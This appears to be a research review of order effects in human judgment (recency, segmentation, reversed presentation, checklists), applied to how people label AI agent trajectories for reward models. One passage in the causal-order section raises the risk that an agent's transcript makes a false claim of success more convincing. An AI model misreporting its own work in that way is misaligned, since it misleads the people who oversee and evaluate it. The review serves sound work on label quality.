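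| *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* | Audit opinion so far | Last rating | Written evidence | Recency appeared in one experiment and was present either way in another |
| Schlottmann | Niceness or amount of treasure so far | Last rating | Simple cards | Recency appeared |

Running overall ratings seem to shift judgments towards late material, which helps when judgments would otherwise favor early material. The frisbee raters favored early clips when they rated only at the end, so running ratings brought them close to balance. In the criminal case, people who judged whole sets of evidence showed no clear order effect, so running ratings created a recency effect. The group that gave one rating per clip does not fit this account well, perhaps because giving a quick overall number takes too little thought to change an impression.

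Moment-by-moment reports work differently because they leave the person with a record to consult. Ariely's volunteers moved their final ratings towards the average of that record, which weights the beginning and end equally. A labeling project gets this benefit only if it asks for a separate final rating or averages the reports itself. The last report alone would be a very poor overall rating. Pinson and Wolf had 20 viewers rate half an hour of video with a slider, and found that each reading reflected at most the last 9 to 15 seconds. Their instructions encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, so other instructions might lengthen that window.

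This short window hardly mattered for clips of eight or nine seconds. The slider's position at the end of a clip had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings from earlier tests of the same clips. In a 20-minute recording of an agent, the final position might reflect little more than the closing summary.

It is hard to separate the effects of the kind of rating and the kind of material in these experiments, because the two varied together. People who rated their experience at each moment were judging pictures or pain, while those who judged written evidence gave running overall ratings. Smith's experiments partly separate the two, because raters watched video but gave overall ratings. Their judgments moved towards late material, as the auditors' and mock jurors' did, which suggests that the kind of rating matters more than the kind of material. None of these experiments tested the combination most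 useful for agent labeling, in which people rate each stretch of evidence on its own and then give a separate final verdict.

### What interim ratings cost

Continuous ratings lag behind the events being rated. Ariely started the cursor in the middle of the scale on every trial, and volunteers took so long to move it where they wanted that he discarded the first four seconds, which made up 40% of the shortest trials. Pinson and Wolf's viewers needed about six to eight seconds to adjust the slider when the picture changed from poor to good. If an agent recording plays at one step every two seconds, the same delay would attach a rating to a point three or four steps too late, and a reward model trained on those ratings could penalize the wrong action. Pausing the recording for each rating, or letting labelers click through it at their own pace, avoids the problem but takes longer.

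The delay may be shorter when quality falls than when it improves. Pinson and Wolf cite evidence from Hamberg and de Ridder that viewers are quick to criticize a loss of quality and slow to reward an improvement. A rater continuously scoring an agent might therefore lower the score soon after an error but take longer to raise it after the agent recovers.

Rating during the sequence also takes attention. Pinson and Wolf worry that viewers may concentrate on moving the slider in the right direction and lose track of its position on the scale. The risk is probably greater for agent episodes, because a labeler who looks away from a terminal log to adjust a slider can miss the one line that explains a failure.

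Early ratings are also less reliable because raters have seen little to compare against. In one of Pinson and Wolf's two viewing orders, a clip recorded on a VHS tape came near the start, before the viewers had seen studio-quality pictures in the test itself. Several of them gave it a perfect score. In the other order it came later, and its ratings agreed better with those from an earlier test. A labeler who rates the opening of an episode before seeing how capable the agent is could make the same mistake. Practice episodes might reduce this error, although Pinson and Wolf's viewers had seen studio-quality pictures in training and still misjudged the tape.

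Fatigue appears manageable when the rating is simple. Aldridge, Hands and colleagues found continuous ratings reliable over 24 minutes, with no signs of drift or tiredness. But their viewers rated only one quality of the picture, and more thorough ratings take much longer. Smith's raters needed 12 seconds to give five ratings. At that pace, rating every step of a 300-step episode would add an hour to the reading time, while rating ten segments would add two minutes.

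Finally, people may become committed to what they have already said. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* found that asking people for judgments along the way can make them change their minds less in response to new evidence. The result matched a prediction from the quantum theory of judgment, based on an analogue of the Zeno effect in physics, in which observing a system very often slows its change. If the same holds for labelers, one who says early on that a trajectory is "going well" would revise that judgment too little after seeing later errors.

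In *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making*, Perini, Gronchi and colleagues found that people stick less closely to their earlier answers after a delay or when they cannot see those answers. Hiding earlier ratings is therefore an easy way to weaken people's commitment to them, but it may also weaken the benefit Ariely observed, which seems to depend on people using their own reports.

In Qiao and Lagnado's study, participants who judged whole sets of evidence also gave a rating halfway through, but this did not commit them to the side they had heard first. Participants who rated every piece showed a recency effect. Together, these results suggest that a few widely spaced ratings are safer than many close ones, at least for evidence of this kind.

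### What carries over to agent episodes

Agent episodes resemble the criminal case more than the television clips. A picture that is blurred at second 5 stays blurred whatever happens at second 25, so averaging moment-by-moment ratings loses nothing important. With an agent, the average would still include the good rating given to a step that only later proves to be a mistake, like the failed backup in the previous section. The success of continuous rating with television clips is therefore weak evidence that it would produce more accurate labels for agents, even if it reduced recency effects.

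Another obstacle is that the experiments that varied order used short sequences: clips of 30 seconds, pain of at most 40 seconds, eight clips of a player or eight pieces of evidence. An episode with hundreds of steps strains memory far more, so labelers would probably rely more on their interim ratings when giving the final one. This could strengthen the pull towards the average that Ariely found, but it could equally strengthen commitment to early mistakes.

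Labelers of agent episodes can usually scroll back, unlike people watching television or feeling pressure on a finger. But Schlottmann found a recency effect with only four cards, which are easy to remember. This is further reason to doubt that scrolling back alone would remove it.

The warning against using the last running rating as the label is the finding that best applies to agent trajectories. The risk appears with written evidence, audits and simple cards, in both adults and children. A project that wants interim ratings can ask labelers about the latest segment alone and collect the final verdict separately. It should also expect the interim questions to change that verdict, as they did in Ariely's experiment even when the pain was constant. Final ratings collected with and without interim questions should therefore be combined only after checking that they agree.

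Scoring each segment as it comes may still favor later segments. *Save the last dance for me (2005)* analyzed jury scores from the Eurovision Song Contest and figure skating championships. In Eurovision, later performers received higher scores both when juries scored everyone at the end and when they scored each act in turn. Skating scores, which were given after each performance, rose in the same way. The juries were comparing separate performers rather than parts of one performance, but a labeler who rates ten segments in a row also gives a series of scores. If those scores creep upwards, the later segments will raise the average for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

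A small trial could measure both problems before a project commits to interim ratings. One random group of labelers would give only a final verdict, and another would rate the segments first. Both groups would judge the same episodes, including some with early errors and some with late ones, to show whether rating segments changes how much each kind of error affects the verdict. The project would also need an independent check on the outcome, such as whether the requested file exists and opens, to tell whether any change is an improvement.

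## Laboratory experiments on dividing a sequence into segments

Breaks in a sequence can weaken order effects even when people give only one rating at the end. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) attributed this to how people remember experiences. Once an experience is over, people remember how good or bad it was overall, but not how it rose and fell. When they later judge several finished experiences together, they rely mainly on the average of these remembered values. On this account, a play in three acts should leave a different impression from the same play without intervals.

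Ariely had seen a hint of this in an earlier pain experiment. After 42 painful trials in about an hour, volunteers rated the whole session. Their ratings of single trials had depended on how the pain rose or fell, but those of the session followed the average intensity of the pain. That experiment had little power to test the idea, so Ariely and Zauberman designed two new ones.

### The arithmetic of segments

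Suppose a person's verdict on an unbroken experience is halfway between its average and its last value. The series 4-5-6-7-8-9 has an average of 6.5 and ends at 9, so the verdict is 7.75. In reverse, the series ends at 4, so the verdict is 5.25. If breaks divide the series, the person judges each part by the same rule and then averages the verdicts.

| Division | Rising series | Falling series | Gap |
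|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Two parts of three values | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Three parts of two values | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six single values | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

In a segment with m values, the last value is (m − 1)/2 above the average if the series rises and equally far below it if the series falls. The rule counts half of that distance, so the two orders differ by (m − 1)/2. For a series that changes at a steady rate, the remaining bias therefore depends on segment length, and adding more segments of the same length to the end of an episode would not increase it.

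Dividing an episode into segments spreads the extra weight of endings over more steps but does not remove it. Under the rule, the last step of an undivided 300-step episode has 301 times the weight of any other step. With ten equal segments, the last step of each segment has 31 times the weight of any other step in that segment. A mistake just before a break would then lower the verdict far more than the same mistake just after the break.

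### Annoying sounds and investments

In the first experiment, 54 students listened to a sound like an emergency broadcast signal and rated how annoying it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The loudness changed in five-second stages in one of four patterns: rising, falling, falling then rising, or rising then falling. All four patterns contained the same total amount of sound. Each student heard every pattern both uninterrupted and divided into parts by five-second silences. One group gave only a final rating, while the other also moved an on-screen marker to report their annoyance from moment to moment.

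| Condition | Patterns with a rising end | Patterns with a falling end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without breaks | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| With breaks | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| Final rating only | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Continuous and final rating | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

The breaks halved the gap, and continuous rating reduced it by a third. The first two rows average over both groups of students, and the last two average over sounds with and without breaks. Ariely and Zauberman found no sign that the benefit of breaks depended on whether people also rated continuously. If the two effects add up, the gap would be about 35 points with neither remedy and 11 with both.

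The silences also gave listeners a rest, which could have changed their ratings for reasons unrelated to memory. But the silences did not significantly change the average annoyance rating. They lowered the high ratings and raised the low ones by similar amounts, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment kept the total time the same. One hundred twenty students answered questions about how they liked to invest, then watched four portfolios that a computer had supposedly chosen to suit them. A chart showed each portfolio as five bars, one per stock. For half of the students the bars rose and fell smoothly, and for the rest they moved in five distinct steps. The students then rated how satisfied they were with their performance as investors.

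Steps and continuous rating both reduced the influence of the pattern again, this time with about equally strong statistical evidence for each. However, steps also make a trend less visible because the bars stand still most of the time, so some of the reduction may have come from seeing less movement rather than from remembering the portfolio in parts.

The pattern still mattered in both experiments after the sequence was divided. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that parts still feel like one experience when they follow each other closely, share a context and receive a joint rating. They also chose mild interruptions to keep the divided and undivided versions similar. Stronger separation, such as having labelers judge each segment on a different day, might reduce the bias further, but these experiments did not test this.

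Ariely and Zauberman also propose that continuous rating works because it leads people to divide the experience themselves. A person who reports low, then medium, then high annoyance has divided it into three periods. Another explanation, suggested in the previous section, is that people use their reports as a record when they give the final rating. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

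The simplest way for a labeling project to apply this remedy is to pause the recording a few times and ask for a single verdict at the end, which requires no extra questions and no formula for combining answers. If the result with sounds carries over to agent trajectories, about half of the order effect would remain. Averaging separate segment ratings by formula might remove more of it, but neither experiment tested this, because all participants gave one overall rating.

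### Where the breaks fall

Ariely and Zauberman (2003), in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, followed up with four more experiments. Improving or worsening trends again strongly affected the overall evaluation, but dividing the experience into more segments weakened that effect and gave the parts more equal weight. Breaks at high or low points changed both the overall evaluation and people's predictions of what would come next. They concluded that people evaluate the components of a sequence much as they evaluate whole sequences. Order effects should therefore persist within each segment.

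The rule from the earlier example shows why the placement of a break could matter. The unbroken series 5-9-5-1-5 has a verdict of 5. A single break after the 9 raises the verdict to 6.2, because the first part then ends on its best moment. Placing the break after the 1 instead lowers the verdict to 4.

This is a problem for agent labeling because the most natural places to cut are often high points. An agent that finishes a subtask tends to save its work and report success, so cutting after each subtask would end every segment on a good impression. If a project cuts one agent's runs by subtask and another's at fixed intervals, the first agent could be rated higher just because of the cuts. Using the same rule for all runs avoids the most obvious unfairness. A project could also shift the cuts by a few steps from one labeler to the next, so that no step always comes just before a break.

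### Independent evidence

Independent replications matter here because a journal later retracted other work that Ariely co-authored. The closest independent studies support averaging across episodes, but they did not compare divided and undivided versions of the same material.

Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, in which a scientific triumph turns into a killing. The students retold the story, and the researchers used each retelling to divide the film into episodes, which the students rated for emotion. The average of the episode ratings predicted the students' overall ratings better than the peak and the end did. But every student saw the scenes in the same order, so the study cannot show how much a different order would have changed the ratings.

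*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier research that found a similar result for whole days. People in samples from three countries reconstructed a day and evaluated it. Their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted their evaluation, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

The wider literature gives less support to the idea that the peak-end rule fails for long or varied experiences. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall evaluations and the peak and end of an experience. The average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well, and the peak-end effect persisted under all the conditions they examined.

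These findings conflict less than they seem to. Strijbosch and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which peaks, ends and averages were often highly correlated. When a good experience also has a good peak and a good end, all three predict the evaluation, so correlations cannot show which of them people used. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only how the material is divided, as Ariely and Zauberman's did. The halving of the gap is therefore a provisional estimate until another team repeats the experiment.

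Breaks may also affect judgments by interrupting people's adaptation to what they are seeing or hearing. *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, in Maclean's, describes a New York University study in which 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*. Those who saw it with commercials preferred it to another sitcom, *Happy Days*, while those who saw it without commercials preferred *Happy Days*. People who listened to a vacuum cleaner, however, found the noise worse after a break. A labeler who has grown used to an agent's clumsy clicking might likewise find it more irritating after a pause. Dividing a trajectory may therefore change the general level of the labels as well as their order effects.

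### How long a segment should be

Research on video quality offers some guidance on how short segments should be. Pinson and Wolf found that viewers' slider readings reflected at most the last 9 to 15 seconds, as mentioned in the previous section. Part of their evidence came from clips that two groups of viewers had rated in separate experiments. The groups' readings agreed poorly after one to three seconds of a clip, but their correlation was stable at 0.92 or higher after seven to nine seconds.

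In another analysis, Pinson and Wolf predicted one group's readings from those of a group that had seen the same clips in a different order. Earlier footage improved the prediction only if viewers had seen it within about the last 14 seconds. The limit was similar, about 15 seconds, for an unbroken one-minute scene, which suggests that it wasn't caused by viewers starting afresh when the scene changed.

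If a recording of an agent plays at one step every two seconds, a 15-second segment covers about seven steps, and a 300-step episode would need 40 segments. The 15-second figure is only a rough guide, because a labeler trying to follow an agent's plan probably keeps more of the past in mind than a viewer rating the picture.

Segments can also be too short to judge. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) had 24 students compare original videos with damaged versions in clips of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The students noticed the damage less well at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10, and their performance did not differ detectably among those three longer durations. When asked for the shortest clips they had felt confident judging, 12 students chose 5 seconds, eight chose 3 seconds and nobody chose 10. Extra time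 helped most with moderate damage. Severe damage was obvious even in short clips, and the faintest damage was hard to see at any length.

One video, a shot of bottles and cans, did not fit the pattern. Near the end, the camera stopped moving and text came into view. Viewers who saw the full ten seconds noticed the damage much better than those whose version ended at seven. Mercer Moss and colleagues suspect that the still picture and the text made the damage easier to see. They had chosen videos that stayed much the same throughout, and they limit their strongest recommendation of five-second clips to such material. Agent episodes rarely stay the same for long, and the only screen showing a failed upload may appear in the last second of one segment or the first second of the next.

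Very long segments may make raters less critical. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite a study in which viewers rated the picture quality of clips lasting one to four minutes significantly higher than that of clips lasting 10 to 30 seconds, perhaps because they became absorbed in the content and stopped looking for faults. Within each group of clips, length made no significant difference. People labeling agent trajectories could also become less critical as they follow the story of a long segment, although following the story is part of their job.

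Shorter clips increase total rating time when a project has to cover the whole episode. Mercer Moss and colleagues calculate that halving clips from ten to five seconds cuts testing time by 40%, assuming each rating takes five seconds to record, but this reduction comes from leaving out half of the video. If a ten-minute recording is rated in full, recording the ratings would add five minutes with ten-second segments and ten minutes with five-second segments. Clips of a second or two are common in reward learning, as a later section describes, but projects there usually sample clips instead of covering every step.

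### Rating only selected parts

Raters can save time by rating only the parts where something seems to change. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 people who played a two-minute shooting game and then watched recordings of their play to mark how excited they had been. A model predicted where excitement would rise or fall sharply. The players annotated clips of at least five seconds around those points, and a program filled in the rest by extending straight lines from the annotated parts.

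Each player tried three methods: annotating the full recording, annotating only selected clips, and watching each selected clip once before annotating it. When players annotated clips without a preview, they found it stressful to react without warning and rated the resulting curves as less accurate. With previews, they reported less effort and more confidence than with full annotation, and judged the curves about equally accurate. Sixteen of the 25 players preferred the method with previews.

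The method did not reliably save time. The selected clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, so watching each clip twice took about 136% of the recording's length. The method is faster than full annotation only if the clips cover less than half of the recording, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions.

Moon and colleagues tested how well straight lines can replace the missing parts of an annotation. They took the players' full annotations, kept only the selected parts and filled the gaps with straight lines. Agreement with the original annotations averaged 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, with large differences between players. The test does not measure any harm from judging clips in isolation, because the players had watched the full recording while annotating.

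PREFAB is weak evidence for dividing agent episodes. It relies on the peak-end rule to select moments and does not test whether this selection reduces order effects. The players had played the game themselves, so they knew what had happened between the clips. If they still had trouble with isolated clips, a labeler who had not seen the rest of the episode would probably have more. A preview helps a labeler get used to a segment but does not show what the agent did before it.

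Selecting clips by visible changes is also risky for agent trajectories because the decisive error often looks like an ordinary step. An agent that saves a file in the wrong folder may show nothing unusual until it fails to find the file much later. The selected clip would contain the failed search, and linear interpolation across the unrated steps would miss the mistaken save.

### Errors that span a boundary

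The benefit and the main drawback of division may both come from people keeping only an overall impression of a finished segment. If they do, the order of events inside it has less influence on the final verdict, but they also lose details they may need later to recognize an error. For example, a labeler who remembers the opening of an episode as "fine" may not remember which folder the agent chose.

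In *CUA-Recovery*, the median delay between an error and its discovery is 17 steps. If the cuts fall at random, a boundary separates two steps that far apart 17% of the time with 100-step segments, 57% of the time with 30-step segments, and always with segments of 17 steps or fewer. The seven-step segments that the video research might suggest would therefore separate at least half of these errors from their discovery.

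The harm a split does depends on who sees the segments. A labeler who watches them all in order can still connect them, with some effort. If different people label the segments, each could receive the task instruction and a short summary of what came before. But the summary would have to mention the folder, and its writer may not yet know that the folder matters.

Overlapping segments keep more of these pairs together. If 30-step segments overlap by 17 steps, at least one segment contains both an error and the step that reveals it, provided they are no more than 17 steps apart. A 300-step episode then needs about 22 segments instead of ten, which more than doubles the reading. Many errors revealed later would still be separated from the step that reveals them, so the project would also need someone to judge the whole episode.

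## Experiments on presentation order and on structured questions

When people judge a whole episode, a labeling project can counterbalance the order in which they see its steps and use a checklist to change the question they answer about it.

Order affects judgments even of items that take seconds to read. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five versions of the task. One version offered hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Two others differed only in whether annotators judged hate speech or offensive language first for each tweet. All five versions used the same tweets, so differences between versions could not come from the tweets. Beck and colleagues (2024) analyzed labels from this collection and found that judgments also depended on the order in which annotators saw the tweets. Tweets are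 short, so order effects can evidently arise without much strain on memory.

Replacing human labelers with models does not make the order of questions harmless. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave 3,000 tweets from the same collection to seven language models in 12 versions of the task. The versions varied how the two questions were asked (offensive language first, hate speech first, or each separately), whether tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the task included a confidence score. As the title indicates, the models' labels were reliable but sensitive to the design.

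### What randomizing and counterbalancing achieve

Suppose watching an episode forward raises its rating by half a point on a ten-point scale, and watching it in reverse lowers it by half a point. Labelers also disagree for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point. The project can show everyone the forward version, choose a direction at random for each labeler, or counterbalance by showing each direction to exactly half of them. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average rating for each option.

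| Labels per episode | Forward only | Random direction | Counterbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Not possible |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With one label per episode, randomizing the presentation order does not make the label more accurate. The rating is still half a point too high or too low, but the direction is now unpredictable. This turns the bias into noise, which shrinks as labels accumulate, while the error of the forward-only method never falls below half a point.

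Randomizing the viewing direction can help a reward model even if each episode has only one label, because the model learns from many episodes. If labelers watch every episode forward, their rating errors correlate with features of the endings, and the model can learn to reward those features. Randomizing the direction removes this correlation.

Some information is still lost when the labels are choices between two runs. Under the logistic rule from the first section, labelers choose a run that is better by 1 unit of reward 73% of the time. If the presentation order randomly adds 1 unit to that run's apparent reward or subtracts 1 unit from it, they choose it 88% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, or 69% on average. A reward model fitted to those choices would rank the runs correctly but estimate the difference as 0.8 instead of 1.

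Full counterbalancing uses every possible order equally often, which becomes impractical as the number of segments grows. Three segments have 6 possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotation, described earlier, needs only as many orders as there are segments, but it keeps most neighbors together. With five segments, the third directly follows the second in four of the five orders. If a good segment makes the next one look worse, rotation leaves most of that effect in place.

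A balanced Latin square counters order effects by placing each item once in every position and once directly after every other item. For four items, the orders are A-B-D-C, B-C-A-D, C-D-B-A and D-A-C-B. This works well for separate episodes in a labeler's queue. Within an episode, such orders would show results before the actions that caused them and jump back and forth, so the practical choice is between forward and reverse order.

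Presenting each episode in a randomly chosen direction and collecting one label for it is enough to estimate the average order effect across a dataset. Finding which episodes have the largest effect requires several labels in each direction for every episode, or at least for every type of episode, such as those with an early error and those with a late one.

Counterbalancing does not require knowing the direction of the bias beforehand. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982) tested the claim that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials, using a simulation that kept the structure of a real trial. The mock jurors showed primacy instead, so a fixed correction for recency would have made their verdicts worse. They gave guilty verdicts most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first.

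### Shuffled pairs of driving videos

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied whether people's beliefs about a self-driving car affect their preferences between videos of its driving. Each participant compared 15 pairs of simulated drives along the same path. One drive in each pair was faster but left little room for error, and the other was slower and safer. The team followed normal practice for preference labels by shuffling the pairs and the order within each pair, and by showing the two videos side by side.

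Shuffling the pairs protects the comparison from a preference for one side of the screen and from fatigue late in the session, but it doesn't change the order of events within a video, since every video still ran from start to finish. The final seconds were especially important because the team designed the pairs to make people think about what the car might do after the video ended. Some extra weight on the ending was therefore appropriate, and shuffling cannot show whether participants gave it too much.

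The same study shows that what people see before the first pair can affect all their later labels. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. In their later labels, those who had seen the crash favored safer drives more than those who had seen good driving. When one person was drawn at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash more often had the safer preferences, by a margin of 31 percentage points. Neither group differed detectably from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered only answers given with extreme confidence.

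In ordinary labeling, the first few episodes of a session could have the same influence as those introductory videos. Shuffling the queue gives different labelers different first episodes, so the effect varies from person to person. But all the labels from one person may still lean the same way, and the project would need more people to average this out, since collecting more labels from the same person would not.

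### Showing evidence out of order

An experiment with auditors comes close to testing reversed presentation. In *"Order Effects" Revisited* (2006), auditors read good and bad evidence about a company and judged whether it could stay in business (a going-concern judgment). They showed about as much recency when the evidence had no dates as when it had dates and appeared in chronological order. When the order varied independently of the dates, so that old evidence could come last, the auditors took the dates into account and the recency effect fell significantly.

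People can apparently put events back in order mentally if they know when each one happened, so labelers who watch an episode in reverse should see step numbers or timestamps. But dates may shift the extra weight from the evidence people saw last to the evidence with the latest date, rather than remove it. The auditors who had dated evidence chose audit opinions that matched its trend over time.

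A normal forward viewing cannot separate these two influences because the last step to happen is also the last one the labeler sees. Showing the episode in reverse separates them. Suppose that, in forward viewings, an error at the end of an episode lowers the rating by 0.8 points more than the same error at the beginning, and that in reversed viewings the difference is 0.2 points. Half the difference between these two figures, 0.3 points, comes from seeing the error last, and half their sum, 0.5 points, comes from the error having happened last.

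Averaging the two directions removes the 0.3 points and leaves the 0.5. Keeping the 0.5 points is good if labelers are judging the final state of the computer, because a late error is less likely to have been fixed. If they are judging how carefully the agent worked throughout, the remaining 0.5 points are a bias.

The calculation assumes that people understand the episode equally well forward and in reverse. The auditors' task hardly tested this assumption, since each piece of evidence about a company makes some sense by itself. But a click on "Confirm" means very little to someone who is reading a trajectory in reverse and has not yet seen what the agent was confirming.

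### Why causal order matters

The main objection to reversed presentation comes from research on juries. According to the story model of psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened and why, then look for the verdict that fits it best. As Hastie and Pennington explain in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors cannot assess a statement in isolation because its meaning depends on several others. The steps of an agent episode depend on one another in the same way.

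Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether the order of evidence affects verdicts because some orders make a story easier to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The prosecution always came first. Each side's statements followed either the order of the original events (story order) or the order witnesses gave them in court (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence.

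| Percentage choosing guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's statements in story order raised the share of guilty verdicts by 21.5 percentage points on average, and doing the same for the defence lowered it by 25.5 points. Each condition had only about 32 students, so every percentage in the table has a standard error of seven to nine points, but the main differences are much larger than that.

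Pennington and Hastie (1992) later reported that changing how easily people could build a story affected their verdicts, even though they remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, so forgetting does not explain the earlier result.

When a labeler compares two agent runs, showing one forward and the other in reverse may favor the forward run just because it is easier to follow. The guilty rates were similar, at 59% and 63%, when both sides were presented in the same kind of order. A project that counterbalances step order in a comparison should therefore show both runs forward or both in reverse.

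Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students. Reversed viewing might therefore produce less certain labels even if the average label stays the same. If labelers can choose a tie or state their confidence, a project could check for this by comparing the share of ties or the confidence ratings between forward and reversed viewing.

The jury experiment shows that story order is more persuasive, but not that causal order always gives better labels, because nobody knows which verdict was correct. Hastie and Pennington warn that a consistent and plausible story can sway jurors while they give too little weight to the credibility of its sources. Much of an agent transcript is the agent's own account of what it is doing and why. Reading that account from start to finish may make a false claim of success more convincing, so viewing the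 transcript in reverse could help some labelers see that the actions do not support the claim. Neither the jury experiment nor the auditing experiment used recordings of agents, so neither tested this possibility.

How much a strange order disrupts labelers probably depends on whether they rate once at the end or after each segment. In the 1992 experiments, people who judged only at the end reasoned as the story model describes, while those who judged after every block of evidence made the simple adjustments described in the section on theory. Reversing the order should therefore do more damage to a final rating, which depends on a coherent story, than to separate segment ratings.

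A less drastic option is to show the labeler the outcome first and then let them read the episode forward. Hastie and Pennington observed something similar when they gave two of their cases to four trial judges. The judges knew which facts each verdict required, so they reasoned backwards and looked for evidence on the decisive points. They also spent much more time than jurors on credibility. Four judges are too few to establish that this works better, but it is a natural way to investigate an agent's error. For example, a labeler who sees that a file is missing can look for the step that should have created it.

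What the labeler sees first matters. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, reports that jurors are more likely to reach a verdict that fits a story if they have heard that story in an opening statement. The agent's closing summary, if shown first, would act like an opening statement from the agent. Showing the final state of the files or the website first would reveal the outcome without the agent's interpretation. Either way, the labeler would know the outcome while judging every earlier step, so neither option is suitable for judging whether a decision was sensible at the time.

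### Checklists and other aids

A judge's instructions already give jurors something like a checklist of what a verdict requires. Hastie asked 20 students to read a case in which a company might have to pay punitive damages, then think aloud as they decided. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, and only three organized their thinking around the legal requirements. When the researchers later asked about each requirement, six students said they had considered whether the company's conduct was a gross departure from ordinary care. Only one of the 20 had fully considered every requirement.

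Listing criteria in the labeling guidelines may therefore have little effect on how people reach their verdicts. Requiring an answer to each question at least shows when a labeler skips one. But Hastie suspects that asking students directly about each requirement led them to overstate how much they had considered it, so "Which files did the agent change?" is a better question than "Did you check for side effects?"

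The best evidence that a simple aid can remove recency comes from auditing. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, found recency in the going-concern judgments of staff auditors, who do much of the detailed work before senior colleagues review it. Having the auditors review their own work eliminated the effect and made them less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment. Ashton and Kennedy considered the technique extremely easy to implement, and noted that senior auditors may pick up the bias from staff judgments. The same could happen when a senior reviewer settles disagreements between labelers after reading their verdicts.

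Self-review, like a checklist, makes people return to the evidence before they commit to a judgment, but it is a different intervention. More elaborate structure does not necessarily work better. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, intelligence analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. An experiment on the version that the British Cabinet Office taught to analysts found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the share of participants who showed primacy or recency effects. This result does not rule out a small benefit, but it counts against the idea that breaking a judgment into a table of evidence is enough to correct for order effects.

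Checklists save time in some settings, though perhaps by reducing attention to the evidence. In *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (2002), auditors who used prepared checklists finished faster and spent less time reviewing evidence than those who wrote their own documentation, but the two groups' risk assessments did not differ. Those who wrote their own notes tended to include a higher proportion of positive indicators of fraud, and auditors in general recognized items they had documented more often than items they had not. A labeler with a checklist might likewise miss a problem that none of its questions covers. An open question at the end, such as "Did anything else go wrong?", would give labelers a place to record it.

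Filling in the answers beforehand can also make judgments less accurate. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* deals with audit forms that already contain the previous year's answers. Auditors tend to keep those answers, which makes their ratings less accurate for risks that have changed. Similarly, if a language model completed the checklist and labelers were asked to correct it, they could keep the model's mistakes, including any bias towards confident endings. Leaving the answers blank avoids this but takes more labor.

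Discussion is a possible alternative to forms. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) found that recency affected the judgments of individual auditors from large American firms but was not an important effect when groups made the judgment. Averaging several independent labels is cheaper but is not a substitute for discussion, because labelers who all watched the episode forward can share the same bias. In a group, one member may remind the others of an early error they had discounted. Group discussion multiplies labor costs, so it would make most sense for disputed episodes or a small reference set.

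### How specific questions change the overall rating

Many protocols combine a checklist with an overall rating, but the checklist can distort the rating. Consumer researchers showed this in ten preregistered experiments. In the first two, about 1,000 people each imagined a good and a flawed restaurant visit, and about 1,000 others did the same for a stay in a rented home. Half gave only an overall rating of one to five stars, while the rest also rated aspects such as food, service and value. The extra questions raised the overall ratings of flawed experiences by about 0.3 stars but did not significantly change the ratings of good ones.

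The effect also appeared with real experiences. When 1,944 people recalled a flawed restaurant meal or car ride, those who also rated specific aspects gave it an average of 2.85 stars, against 2.69 for those who gave only an overall rating. In another experiment, people viewed a gallery of three mediocre paintings and one bad one. They gave the gallery an average of 3.24 stars when they rated only the whole and 3.43 when they also rated qualities such as originality. When they also rated each painting, the average was 3.34, a difference just short of statistical significance. Rating each painting is similar to rating each segment of an episode, so segment ratings might also raise the overall rating.

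The researchers considered two explanations. Specific questions might remind people of the good parts of a flawed experience, or people might feel that they had already penalized a fault and did not need to do so again. Asking only about negative aspects raised the overall rating, while asking only about positive aspects did not, which supports the second explanation. An open text box did not raise ratings. It appeared to lower them by a quarter of a star, but this may be because more people abandoned that version of the survey.

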